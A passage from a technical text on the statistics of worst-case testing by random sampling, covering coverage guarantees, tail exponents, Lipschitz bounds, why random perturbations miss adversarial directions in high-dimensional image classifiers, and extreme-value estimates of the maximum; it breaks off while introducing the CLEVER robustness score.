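Suppose a tester checks an image classifier on 1,000 images, with 59 perturbations for each. The confidence is 95% for each image separately, so about 50 of the 1,000 coverage claims can be expected to be false, and the tester doesn't know which. To have 95% confidence in all 1,000 at once, it is enough to divide δ by 1,000. This raises the number of draws per image from 59 to 194, a modest price because N grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. The correction works even if every image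 receives the same set of perturbations. In Python:

```
from math import ceil, log

def draws(coverage, confidence, tests=1):
    return ceil(log((1 - confidence) / tests) / log(coverage))

draws(0.95, 0.95)         # 59
draws(0.95, 0.95, 1000)   # 194
```

A design with fewer draws picks a random image and a random perturbation together, 59 times in all. The result covers 95% of the pairs of image and perturbation, rather than 95% of the perturbations of each image. The remaining 5% could consist of every perturbation of one image in twenty, and the test would establish nothing about those images.

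Stopping early because the results look good also weakens the guarantee. A tester who plans 59 draws but stops after ten, having seen no large deviation, has a confidence of only 40% in a coverage of 95%. Waiting for the sample maximum to settle is a more tempting version of the same mistake. If the tester stops after k draws in a row without a new record, and the deviation is continuous, the coverage falls short of 1 − ε with probability

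1 − exp(−Σ (1 − ε)^j / j),

where the sum runs over every j greater than k. For k = 20 and ε = 5%, this is about 18%. The tester would have to wait for 38 draws without a record to bring it down to 5%.

Taking more draws than planned does no harm, whatever the reason, because the coverage can only grow. A safe rule is to fix a minimum N in advance, take at least that many draws and keep them all. Stopping early is also harmless if a draw has already violated the specification and the tester only wants to prove that the system fails.

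If a tester does five runs of 59 draws and reports only the one with the lowest sample maximum, the confidence in 95% coverage drops from 95% to 78%. Pooling the five runs would give 295 draws and more than 99.9% confidence.

The draws must also be independent of the system under test. If an engineer finds a bad perturbation among the 59, repairs the system and tests it again on the same 59, a good result may only show that the repair works for those perturbations. Each new version therefore needs fresh draws. If the engineer keeps producing versions until one passes, each attempt also adds another chance of passing by luck. The number of attempts isn't known in advance, so the engineer can allow the first attempt half of δ, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, which keeps the total from exceeding δ. For 95%/95%, this takes 72 draws for the first version, 86 for the second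 and 99 for the third.

### A finite list of perturbations

Sometimes the region is a list, such as 200 ways of rewording a question. If one of K perturbations is worse than all the others, N draws without replacement include it with probability N/K, in which case the sample maximum equals the true maximum. For example, 59 draws from a list of 200 find the worst perturbation 29.5% of the time.

The same 59 draws include at least one of the ten worst perturbations 97% of the time. The coverage guarantee can sound much stronger than it is because it is also about including one of the worst few, not the single worst. To be 95% sure of including the single worst, the tester would have to try 190 of the 200, which is almost as much work as trying them all.

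Drawing with replacement wastes some draws on repeats. The chance of finding the worst of K perturbations in N draws is then 1 − (1 − 1/K)^N, which is about 26% for 59 draws from 200. It reaches only 63% after 200 draws, whereas 200 draws without replacement are certain to include the worst perturbation.

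## How fast the sample maximum approaches the true maximum

The coverage guarantee leaves the size of the gap open. That size depends on the exceedance fraction p(t), which in most regular cases follows a power law when t is small:

p(t) ≈ c·t^α.

The tail exponent α sets how fast the gap shrinks, and the constant c sets its scale.

### From the exponent to the rate

When p(t) is small, the probability (1 − p(t))^N that the gap exceeds t is close to exp(−N·p(t)), so

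P(gap > t) ≈ exp(−cN·t^α).

Setting the probability to one half and solving for t gives the median gap:

median gap ≈ (ln 2 / (cN))^(1/α).

The typical gap therefore shrinks like N^(−1/α), so halving it takes 2^α times as many draws. The gap that 95% of runs stay below shrinks at the same rate, with ln 20 (about 3.0) in place of ln 2.

The same formula describes the whole distribution of the gap. If W is the gap multiplied by (cN)^(1/α), then for large N the probability that W exceeds w is exp(−w^α), which does not depend on N. This is a Weibull distribution. More draws therefore shrink every percentile of the gap by the same factor.

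Zhou and Spall credit Dórea with this limit for exact evaluations, and prove that it also holds for their noisy version of random search if α is greater than 2. For smaller α they prove only an upper bound on the gap, because their allowance for noise then determines the rate. With six inputs and α = 3, the predicted median of the scaled gap is 0.885. In a simulation of 512 runs, the median was 0.96 after a thousand steps, when the allowance for noise was still slowing the search, and 0.84 after a million.

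### Exponents for the standard shapes

Suppose the deviation has a smooth peak inside the region. Near the peak it falls with the square of the distance, so the points where it is within t of M form an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √t. In d dimensions the volume is proportional to (√t)^d, which gives α = d/2. *Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* gives a matching upper bound of order N^(−2/d) on the expected gap.

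If the effect is linear and the region is a ball, the worst point lies on the surface. The points whose effect is within t of M form a cap whose depth is proportional to t and whose width is proportional to √t in each of the other d − 1 directions, so the exponent is 1 + (d − 1)/2 = (d + 1)/2.

In a cube, a linear effect that involves every input is largest at a corner. The near-worst points fill a small region at that corner whose width is proportional to t in each of the d directions, so α = d.

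The table shows how many times as many draws it takes to halve the gap.

| Shape | α | 2 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth peak inside the region | d/2 | 2 | 5.7 | 32 |
| Linear effect over a ball | (d + 1)/2 | 2.8 | 8 | 45 |
| Linear effect at the corner of a cube | d | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |

The last row is the least favourable case, and it is common. Testers of neural networks often let every input change by up to the same amount, which makes the region a cube, and a network is usually close to linear over a small enough cube.

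The contrast between the ball and the cube also appears in the geometric problem of estimating a body from random points drawn from it. Brunel (2015), in *Uniform Behaviors of Random Polytopes under the Hausdorff Metric*, studies the convex hull of the points, the smallest convex set that contains them all, as an estimate of the body. The error he measures equals the largest gap between the true maximum and the sample maximum over all linear effects of unit strength. For uniform draws, he proves that the estimate is, in a certain sense, most accurate for bodies with a smooth boundary, such as the ball, and least accurate for polytopes, such as the cube.

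In all three formulas, d counts only the directions that affect the output near the worst point. If a system has three inputs and its output equals the first, a whole face of the cube attains M, and α is 1 instead of 3. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, make the same point about random search over hyperparameters, the settings an engineer chooses before training a model. They derive the exponent d/2, where d is the rank of the matrix of second derivatives at the best setting, so a hyperparameter with no effect on the curvature there does not add to d.

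Lourie and his co-authors tested the power law, with an added term for the noise from random seeds, on 1,024 training runs each of a small language model, a fine-tuned text classifier and an image classifier. The law fitted the results closely over a third to a half of the search space, although they chose by eye where the fit should begin. So for losses of this kind, the law can hold well away from the peak.

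With many inputs, the small-t formula can be badly wrong for any practical number of draws. *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence* considers how many draws from a cube with 20 inputs and sides of length 1 are needed for a 90% chance that at least one lands within 0.9 of a randomly placed target. The formula predicts 734, using the volume of the whole ball around the target. The true number is about 54,000, because much of that ball lies outside the cube.

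### The example network in full

The worst point of the example network is (2, 1.5), on the right-hand edge of the square. The output rises by 6 per unit going down the edge from this point and by 14 per unit going up. The points on the edge whose output is within t of the worst case therefore run from t/6 below the worst point to t/14 above it. Inside the square, such points extend furthest from the edge along the line x₂ = 0.75x₁, where the output is −16.5x₁, so they reach t/16.5 to the left of the edge.

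Together they form a triangle with base t/6 + t/14 = 5t/21 and height t/16.5 = 2t/33. Its area is 5t²/693. Dividing by 16, the area of the square, gives

p(t) = 5t²/11,088 = t²/2217.6.

The formula is exact up to t = 15, where the triangle reaches the bottom of the square. So α = 2 and c = 1/2217.6, and the median gap is about 39.2/√N.

| Draws | Median sample maximum | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
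| 10 | 26.8 | 12.2 |
| 59 | 33.9 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 37.8 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 38.6 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 38.9 | 0.12 |

Individual runs scatter widely around these medians. With 1,000 draws, 90% of runs give a sample maximum between 36.4 and 38.7.

To come within 1% of M, the sample maximum must reach 38.61. Only about one draw in 14,600 is that high, so reaching it with 95% probability takes about 43,700 draws. Coming within 10% with the same probability takes only 436, because with α = 2, reducing the gap to a tenth requires a hundred times as many draws.

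Because this network has no bias terms, the worst case must lie on the edge of the square, and sampling uniformly along that edge takes far fewer draws. The edge is 16 units long and the near-worst part of it measures 5t/21, so p(t) = t/67.2 and α falls to 1. Then 515 draws are enough to come within 1% of the true maximum with 95% probability.

The exponent of 2 is not specific to these weights. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many pieces and its output is linear on each. If a single point attains M, the near-worst set around it grows in proportion to t in every direction, so α = d.

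Perakis and Tsiourvas (2022), in *Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling*, draw a random input, identify the piece that contains it, and find the best point on that piece by linear programming, a fast and exact method for linear problems. In the example network, two pieces meet at the worst point and together fill 40% of the square. If the tester solves for the lowest output on each sampled piece, each draw has a 40% chance of finding the exact maximum of 39, and six draws find it with 95% probability.

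Their general formula for the number of draws should be used with more caution. In the notation used here, it gives ln(1/δ)/ε^α as the number of draws needed to come within ε of the maximum with probability 1 − δ, which leaves out the constant c. For plain sampling of the example network, it would give 20 draws instead of 43,700. It also assumes that the optimised values have a smooth distribution near the maximum, but a network with finitely many pieces can produce only finitely many optimised values.

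### A guarantee from a Lipschitz constant

None of these rates gives a tester a guarantee on M. For that, the tester needs to know something about how the system behaves between the samples, usually a Lipschitz constant L, which is the most the output can change per unit of distance in the input.

Suppose that no point of the region is further than r from an evaluated point. Then some evaluated point lies within r of the worst one, and its deviation is at least M − L·r. The sample maximum is at least as large as that, so

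M ≤ M_N + L·r.

In the example network, the output changes fastest on the piece where it equals −27x₁ + 14x₂, so L = √(27² + 14²) = √925, or about 30.4. To bring L·r down to 0.39, which is 1% of M, r must be at most 0.0128. A tester can divide the square into small squares and evaluate the centre of each. The corners of a small square are the points furthest from its centre, so its sides can be at most √2 × 0.0128, or 0.0181. That takes 221 small squares in each direction, or 48,841 evaluations.

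This is close to the 43,700 random draws that come within 1% with 95% probability, but the grid is certain to come within 1%, and the tester needs to know only L. The figure for random draws came from the exact formula for p(t), which nobody has for a real system.

The number of evaluations rises steeply with the number of inputs, d. The corners of a d-dimensional cube with side s are s√d/2 from its centre. If every input still has a range of 4, and L and the allowance of 0.39 stay the same, the grid needs about (156√d)^d points.

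| Inputs | Grid points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 48,841 |
| 3 | 20 million |
| 4 | 9.5 billion |
| 5 | 5.2 trillion |
| 10 | 9 × 10²⁶ |

Arranging these points better reduces the number needed but does not remove the growth. *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence* cites Sukharev's result that, when the tester knows only L and the number of evaluations is fixed, the points that leave the smallest gaps give the best possible worst-case guarantee. This holds even when compared with methods that use earlier results to choose each new point.

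The inequality also holds for random points instead of a grid, but random points leave larger gaps, and the tester must still find the size of the largest gap. According to the same source, checking numerically that balls around a given set of points cover the whole region is extremely hard beyond about ten dimensions.

Marzari and colleagues avoid this step by settling for a probability. Every point within t/L of the worst one has a deviation within t of M, so it is enough for one draw to land in that ball. Their Theorem 3.5 states that

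P(gap ≤ t) ≥ 1 − exp(−N·V_d·(t/L)^d),

where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. As printed, the theorem uses the volume of the ball as the probability of hitting it, which is correct only if the region has volume 1 and contains the whole ball. For the example network, it promises a gap of at most 0.39 with 95% probability after 5,800 draws, when the true probability is 33%. A valid version for this square divides the exponent by 16, for the area, and by a further 4, because the worst point could be in a corner with only a quarter of the disc inside the square. It then requires about 371,000 draws. That is more than eight times the number actually needed, since the deviation falls much more slowly than L allows in most directions.

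The tester also needs a value for L. For a ReLU network, multiplying together the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector always gives a valid value, but often one larger than necessary. In the example network, the product is 52.8 instead of 30.4, which increases the grid to about 147,000 points. The steepest slope among the sampled points is not a reliable substitute, because it is also a sample maximum and tends to be too low, and the inequality can fail if L is too small.

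### Why a flat curve does not show convergence

A plot of M_N against N levels off for every system, because the Nth draw has at most one chance in N of setting a record. Doubling the number of draws therefore leaves M_N unchanged at least half the time, and a run of 10,000 draws sets at most about ten records on average, counting the first draw. Testers often stop when the curve levels off, but this does not by itself show that M_N is close to the true maximum.

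*Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) shows that, in the long run, the draw numbers at which records occur grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, per record on average. The proof uses only the order of the values, so the number of draws without a new record doesn't indicate how far the sample maximum is from the true maximum.

The height of the steps contains some information, but it can also be misleading. With α = 10, doubling the number of draws closes only about 7% of the gap to M, so the curve looks almost level while it is still far below M.

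The sample maximum can level off far below the true maximum and stay there for many draws. Suppose two inputs can each change by at most 2, and the deviation is zero except at two peaks. The broad peak has height 10 at the perturbation (−1, 0) and falls linearly to zero at a distance of 1. The narrow peak has height 30 at (1, 1) and falls linearly to zero at a distance of 0.01. The true maximum is therefore 30, but only about one draw in 115,000 lands close enough to the centre of the narrow peak to give a deviation above 10.

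| Draws | Median sample maximum if all draws miss the narrow peak | Probability that no draw exceeds 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 99.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 91.6% |
| 100,000 | 9.9 | 41.8% |

A tester who stops at 10,000 draws will usually conclude, wrongly, that the maximum is about 10, having seen the sample maximum rise from 8.1 to 9.4 and then to 9.8. Estimating α from the data and extrapolating the curve would give the same wrong answer, because the distance to 10 shrinks like N^(−1/2), as expected for a peak of this shape with two inputs.

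Repeating the test offers little protection. Five runs of 10,000 draws would all stay below 10 about 65% of the time. Agreement between runs can also be a sign of a large exponent. By the Weibull formula, when α = 10, 90% of runs have gaps between 0.77 and 1.16 times the median gap, so the runs agree closely even if all of them are far from M.

Random draws can miss the higher peak even when it is not narrow in any single input, if there are many inputs. Zhou and Spall simulate a partly shaded solar array whose power has a peak of 100 watts and a lower one of 95, both equally rounded, and start the search on the lower peak. The settings that give more than 95 watts fill a ball with half the radius of the search region. The chance that a random draw lands in that ball is 1 in 4 with two inputs, 1 in 64 with six, and about 1 in a million with 20. With 20 inputs, the search would typically stay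 at 95 watts for several hundred thousand draws.

Engineers face the same difficulty when they test structures. In *Efficient Load Sampling for Worst-Case Structural Analysis Under Force Location Uncertainty*, Wang, Ulu and colleagues (2018) look for the contact point where an external force causes the highest stress in an object. Their method simulates a small sample of contact points, fits a simple model to the results, and then simulates the points that the model ranks highest. On three test objects with 3,914 to 5,348 possible contact points, it found the true maximum with no more than 65 simulations. They call the lack of a stopping criterion an important limitation, because they could tell how many simulations were enough only by comparing the result with the known maximum.

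Knowing a bound on the Lipschitz constant L would let the tester detect the false plateau in the two-peak case, where the narrow peak has a slope of 3,000. If L were known to be at most 30, every point within a distance of two thirds from a point with a deviation of 30 would have a deviation above 10. If that disc lay inside the region, it would fill 8.7% of it, and a hundred draws would all miss it in only about one in 9,000 runs.

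## Why sampling fails in regions with many dimensions

In the example network, the largest value found in a thousand random draws is typically 37.8, close to the true maximum of 39. But that network has only two inputs, while a small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 3,072. With that many inputs, the largest deviation in 2,000 draws can be as little as 6% of M. The simplest case that shows why is a linear effect over a ball.

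### A random direction is almost perpendicular to the worst one

Suppose that changing an image by δ lowers a classifier's margin by g·δ, where g is a fixed vector, and let this drop be the deviation. In a ball of radius r, the deviation is largest when δ points along g and has length r, so the maximum is M = r|g|. A perturbation of length r at an angle θ to g produces a deviation of M cos θ.

This fraction is usually tiny when the number of dimensions, d, is large. A ball is symmetric in every direction, so we can rotate the axes until g lies along the first one. Then cos θ is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d, and the typical size of cos θ is 1/√d. For 3,072 inputs this is 0.018, or an angle of about 89 degrees. About 95% of random directions are within two degrees of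 perpendicular to g.

More draws help very little. For large d, cos θ is nearly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d, and the largest of N standard Gaussian values grows roughly like √(2 ln N). The sample maximum is therefore a little less than M√(2 ln N / d). The table gives the exact medians.

| Inputs | 2,000 draws | 1,000,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.3% of M | 99.99% of M |
| 10 | 81% | 94% |
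| 100 | 33% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 10.7% | 15.2% |
| 3,072 | 6.1% | 8.7% |
| 150,528 | 0.9% | 1.2% |

The last row corresponds to a colour image with 224 × 224 pixels. For the small image, 500 times as many draws raise the result only from 6.1% to 8.7% of M. Counting movement in both directions has the same effect as doubling the number of draws, so 2,000 draws then reach 6.4%. The tail exponent for this shape, (d + 1)/2, is 1,536.5 here, but it describes the approach to M only once the sample maximum is close to M. No feasible number of draws gets it that close.

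### A bound on the chance of finding a failure

The same geometry limits how often random draws change a classifier's answer. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, consider an input at a distance ε from a flat decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches from one class to another. Their Theorem 1 states that a uniform draw from a ball of radius r around the input, with r at least ε, crosses the boundary with a probability of at most

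½(1 − ε²/r²)^(d/2).

The formula comes from bounding the volume of the cap, the part of the ball beyond the boundary. Every point in the cap is on the far side of the boundary and within √(r² − ε²) of the boundary point nearest to the input, so the cap fits inside half of a smaller ball with that radius, centered at that point. The smaller ball's volume is (1 − ε²/r²)^(d/2) times the larger ball's, so the cap takes up at most half that fraction of the larger ball.

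For a linear effect, crossing a boundary at a tenth of the radius is the same as reaching 10% of M. With 3,072 inputs, the bound puts the probability of this at no more than about one in ten million per draw, so a tester needs at least ten million draws on average. The true number is higher, about 73 million, because the cap fills only part of the half-ball. The bound also implies that, on average, at most one draw in 2,000 reaches 6.7% of M.

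Sampling from a Gaussian or uniformly from a cube has the same problem. Sutton and colleagues point out that these samples also have almost constant length in high dimensions, so they behave much like samples from a ball.

### A linear effect over a cube

If each input can change by at most a, the region is a cube. Suppose all entries of g have the same size. The effect reaches M only if every input changes by the full amount a in its harmful direction. In a random draw, about half of the inputs move the opposite way, and their effects largely cancel those of the others.

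If all entries of g are equal in size, the standard deviation of the total effect is M/√(3d), or M/96 for 3,072 inputs. The largest effect in 2,000 draws is then typically about 3.5% of the worst-case effect M, and reaching 10% takes around 3 × 10²¹ draws. If g points in a random direction, so that some entries are much larger than others, 2,000 draws reach about 4.4%. Drawing only corners of the cube, where each input changes by exactly +a or −a, raises the figure for equal entries from 3.5% to 6.1%.

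When each input has a fixed limit, the typical length of a random perturbation grows with √d. The sample maximum becomes a smaller share of M as d increases, but it does not necessarily shrink in absolute terms. Sutton and colleagues therefore advise care when applying their fixed-radius results to tests that limit each input separately.

### The square root of the dimension

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) calculates that, for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, random noise must be at least 15 times the length of the worst-case perturbation to change the label in even 1% of draws.

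Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the analysis to nonlinear classifiers. They showed that if the decision boundary curves very little, the distance one must move in a single random direction to change the label is √d times the shortest distance to the boundary, up to a constant factor. For the large colour images in their tests, √d is about 400.

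They also analyse picking m random directions and then searching for the worst combination of them, which lowers the ratio to √(d/m). With m at 1% of d, a perturbation only ten times the shortest possible length is enough. In tests on four image classifiers, using 1,000 images for each, the average ratios at that setting were 4% to 10% above the prediction.

Those measurements do not include single random directions, for which the theory requires an even flatter boundary. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, tested fully random noise on 200 images with VGG-19, a large image classifier. Their formula predicts that 1.5% of draws from a ball will change the label once the noise is about 200 times as large as the worst-case perturbation. They report that the formula accurately predicted the measured values.

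This robustness to random noise can be useful. Franceschi and colleagues treated the rounding of pixel values as noise drawn uniformly from a cube, and found that most images could be stored with as few as three bits per colour value without changing the label.

The factor √(d/m) also shows that a short search can beat random draws. If the effect is linear and the image has 3,072 inputs, a tester can measure the deviation along 31 random perpendicular directions and combine them, weighting each by its measured deviation. The combined perturbation reaches about 10% of M. This takes 33 runs, including one on the undisturbed input and one to check the result. Independent random draws would take about 73 million runs to reach the same level. Using all 3,072 directions takes 3,074 runs and finds M itself.

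### Two thousand random draws against one gradient attack

Sutton and colleagues compared random draws with a deliberate attack on several sets of images. For the three sets of small images, they trained a separate network to tell each pair of classes apart. They then computed the direction in which a small change to the image raises the network's error fastest, tried 256 step sizes along it, and recorded the shortest step that changed the label.

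For each image they could attack this way, they drew 2,000 perturbations from balls with radii of 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the length of the successful attack. An image counted as flipped if any of the 2,000 changed its label. They also tested two ready-made networks on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives their results for images not used in training. For the small images, each figure is the median over several two-class tasks.

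| Images | Inputs | Attack succeeded | Flipped at 2 times | Flipped at 5 times | Flipped at 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

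The last three columns are shares of the images for which the attack succeeded. On ImageNet, the smaller radii caused almost no flips, so the paper omits the detailed figures.

On CIFAR-10, a tester using 2,000 random draws at five times the length of the attack would find no failure in about 97% of the images that a single gradient direction could flip. When random draws did flip an image, usually only a small share of them did. In two examples at ten times the attack's length, 83 of the 2,000 draws flipped an image of a cat and 4 flipped an image of an aeroplane.

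### Why real networks flip more often than the linear prediction

These rates are low, but most are far higher than a flat boundary at the recorded distance would produce. With 3,072 inputs and a flat boundary, 2,000 draws at ten times that distance would flip at most 0.02% of images, but on CIFAR-10 they flipped 40.57%. At five times the distance, the predicted share is below 10⁻²⁴, but the draws flipped 2.57%. If the boundary were flat, 2,000 draws would have an even chance of flipping an image only at a radius of about 16 times the distance to the boundary, or about 114 times for the ImageNet images.

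One reason is that the recorded distances are too large. The attack follows one straight line, so the nearest part of the boundary may be closer than the point where that line crosses it. If the true distance were 61% of the recorded one, 2,000 draws at ten times the recorded distance would flip a CIFAR-10 image in half of all runs. For the cat, a flat boundary 0.61 from the image would explain the 83 successes, but the recorded distance is 1.94.

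The results at the smallest radius prove that some of the recorded distances to the boundary are too large. No perturbation shorter than the true distance can change the label, whatever the boundary's shape, but in one of the traffic-sign tasks, random perturbations no longer than the attack's changed the label of 1.84% of the images. The search used step sizes about 0.02 apart, which may explain some of these cases, because it would overestimate the distance for an image almost on the boundary.

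The other likely reason is curvature. Suppose the deviation is g·δ + c|δ|², where c is positive. The linear part is small for a random draw because δ is almost perpendicular to g. The curved part depends only on the length of δ, which in high dimensions is close to the full radius r for almost every draw. The curved part is therefore close to its maximum, cr², and quadruples when the radius doubles.

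In this way, large random noise can push an image across the boundary even if its direction is unrelated to the worst-case direction. The noise was ten times as long as the attack, and one of the draws that changed the cat image's classification altered some colour values by as much as 1.65 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The experiment compared the random draws with only one simple attack, so it cannot separate the two causes. Gradient search would give shorter distances and show how much of the discrepancy remains.

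The number of inputs does not by itself determine the share of images flipped, either. Across all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the share flipped at ten times the length ranged from 4.73% for deer and horses to 58.79% for dogs and trucks, although every image has 3,072 inputs. Sutton and colleagues suggest that the low rates on ImageNet may come from its much larger images, but the networks and classes differ too.

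*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) uses image sets designed to isolate the effect of resolution and reports strong evidence that vulnerability to deliberate attacks grows with the number of input dimensions. It leaves open whether the main cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or some property of neural networks.

### When many dimensions do no harm

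The coverage guarantee implies that random sampling works well in any number of dimensions if the harmful perturbations fill a large enough share of the region, such as 5%. In an extreme case, a system's deviation equals the length of the perturbation, and a single draw from a ball with 3,072 dimensions has an even chance of reaching 99.98% of M.

Sampling also works in a cube if the effect depends on only a few inputs. Each input varies independently of the others, so the irrelevant ones don't affect the estimate. If a single input determines the output, 2,000 draws typically reach 99.9% of M. If ten inputs matter equally, the same number of draws typically reaches 59%, whether the cube has ten dimensions or 3,072.

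This does not hold for a ball, where all the inputs share one limit on the total length of the perturbation. A random draw puts almost all of that length into the irrelevant inputs and leaves about r/√d for the one that matters. In a ball with 3,072 dimensions, the largest effect among 2,000 draws is only 6.1% of M, even if the output depends on a single input. Because a ball is the same in every direction, an effect along one axis is no easier to find than any other linear effect. A tester who knows which inputs matter can remedy this by perturbing only those.

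Franceschi and colleagues give a formula for how much larger random noise must be than the worst-case perturbation to change the output of a linear classifier with weights w in d dimensions. If the noise is drawn from a ball, the factor is about √d, whatever the weights are. If it is drawn from a cube, the factor is about the sum of the absolute weights divided by the length of w, which is 1 if only one weight differs from zero and √d if all weights have the same size.

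Sampling from a cube can therefore fail even when the effect is low-dimensional. If the output depends only on the average brightness of an image, the effect has a single direction, but that direction weights every pixel equally. Two thousand draws then reach about 3.5% of M, as in the cube with equal entries.

The perturbations may also vary in only a few directions. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) reports that random, meaning-preserving changes to prompts substantially affected performance, which seems to contradict the results of Sutton and colleagues. The paper attributes the difference to the models' internal representations, which for each task varied mainly along four or five directions. If random changes to a prompt shift the representations mostly along those directions, a random draw has a fair chance of coming close to the worst perturbation.

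Sutton and colleagues describe another exception, in which typical inputs lie very close to the boundary. In their example, two classes fill the two halves of a ball of radius 1, separated by a flat boundary. In high dimensions, most of the volume of each half lies near that boundary. With 3,072 dimensions, half of all inputs are within about 0.012 of it.

A random perturbation drawn from a ball of radius 1 moves an input about 0.018 towards or away from the boundary, which changes the label about a quarter of the time. As the number of dimensions grows, the typical distance to the boundary and the typical movement towards it shrink at the same rate, so the chance of changing the label does not fall to zero.

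Moving the two halves apart so that every input is at least 0.1 from the boundary reduces the chance of a flip to at most one in ten million per draw. Sutton and colleagues conclude that the margin between the data and the boundary keeps random tests from revealing a classifier's weakness.

Without a margin, random draws find failures easily because the boundary is so close, even though they still come nowhere near the worst perturbation.

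## Estimating the maximum beyond the largest value seen

The sample maximum is a single draw, but the values just below it also carry information. How they thin out depends partly on how far they are from the upper end of the distribution, M. Extreme value theory uses this pattern to estimate M. Any such estimate relies on an assumption about the part of the tail that no draw has reached, usually the power law p(t) ≈ c·t^α.

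### Two methods for the end point

Call the largest deviation in the sample Y₁, the second largest Y₂ and so on, so that Y₁ is the sample maximum. The simplest estimate adds the spacing between the top two values:

estimate of M = Y₁ + (Y₁ − Y₂).

Under the power law, the average spacing is 1/α of the average gap, so the estimate is right on average if α is 1. This is the case for a smooth peak with two inputs, or for draws along the edge of the example network's square. The estimate closes half of the average gap if α is 2 and a tenth if α is 10. A tester who knows α can instead add α times the spacing, which is right on average for any α.

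An upper limit with a stated confidence takes one more step. For each draw, consider the share of the region with a larger deviation. These shares are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Once Y₂ is known, the share above Y₁ is therefore equally likely to be any fraction of the share above Y₂. Under the power law, that fraction is the ratio of the two gaps, raised to the power α. Solving for M gives, with probability 1 − q,

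M ≤ Y₁ + (Y₁ − Y₂) / ((1 − q)^(−1/α) − 1).

Marzari and colleagues take this kind of limit from a 1981 paper by Laurens de Haan on estimating the minimum of a function from its smallest sampled values. The method also estimates the exponent. For a maximum, the formula is

α ≈ ln ν / ln((Y₃ − Y_ν) / (Y₂ − Y₃)),

where ν is a rank further down the sample. As N grows, ν must grow too, but it must become a vanishing share of N. Marzari and colleagues use N^0.85.

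Both methods need independent draws and exact evaluations. The limit also needs the power law to hold from M down to Y₂, and the estimate of α needs it to hold down to Y_ν, which may be far below M.

### A sample from the example network

Suppose 1,000 draws from the example network give the deviations in the table, each close to the median for its rank.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
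| Deviation | 37.8 | 37.1 | 36.6 | 34.4 | 24.1 |

The two largest sampled values are 0.7 apart, so the simple estimate is 38.5. Since α is 2 for this network, the spacing should be doubled, which gives 39.2. The true maximum is 39, so the error is 0.2, compared with 1.2 for the largest sampled value, 37.8. Other samples can give worse estimates, because the spacing is below 0.1 in about one sample in ten and above 1.5 in about one in ten.

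De Haan's formula with ν = 100 estimates α at 1.43, but the correct value is 2. Even with the correct α, the 95% upper limit is 64.7. Both certified bounds from the first section, 62 and 48, are lower and hold without any assumption about the tail.

The limit is so wide because it relies on a single spacing. A tester can apply the same argument to the k-th largest value. The k − 1 larger deviations then have shares spread uniformly below the share of the k-th, and Y₁ has the smallest of them. The limit becomes

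M ≤ Y₁ + (Y₁ − Y_k) / (b^(−1/α) − 1), where b = 1 − q^(1/(k−1)).

With k = 10 and α = 2, the 95% limit falls to 41.7, but the power law has to hold down to the tenth-largest value. It does here, although the tester would have to assume this for a real system.

### Why a large exponent defeats extrapolation

The table describes the top of a sample for different exponents. Both distances are averages, in units of the average spacing between the two largest values.

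| α | From the largest to the tenth largest | From the largest to M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 20 |

The tester can measure the first distance but wants to know the second. Between α = 10 and α = 20, the first hardly changes (3.2 against 3.0), while the second doubles. Random variation between samples easily hides such a small difference. For large α, the top values give roughly the second distance divided by α, so a tester who cannot estimate α cannot work out the second distance.

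De Haan's estimate of the exponent has the same problem. If α is 10 and the power law holds exactly, 350,000 draws with ν = N^0.85 typically give an estimate of about 2.8. The estimate converges to 10 as N grows, but far too slowly to be useful.

Knowing the exponent α may not help either. For a linear effect over a ball in 3,072 dimensions, the largest of 2,000 draws is typically 6.1% of the true maximum M, and the gap between the top two draws is about 0.5% of M. Adding this gap to the largest draw gives an estimate of 6.6% of M. Multiplying the gap by the correct α, 1,536.5, before adding it gives an estimate more than seven times M, because the power law holds only close to M, and none of the draws fell there.

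### CLEVER: estimating the steepest slope

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used end-point estimation for CLEVER, a robustness score that doesn't depend on any particular attack. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest harmful perturbation, but a guarantee needs a lower limit, which CLEVER estimates from a Lipschitz constant.

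For an image x₀ and a chosen wrong class, let g be the score of the predicted class minus the score of the wrong class. If the gradient norm of g is at most L everywhere within a distance R of x₀, a perturbation smaller than both g(x₀)/L and R cannot raise the wrong class's score above the predicted class's. The smallest valid L is the largest gradient norm in that ball, so, like M, it is a maximum over a region. CLEVER estimates it as follows.

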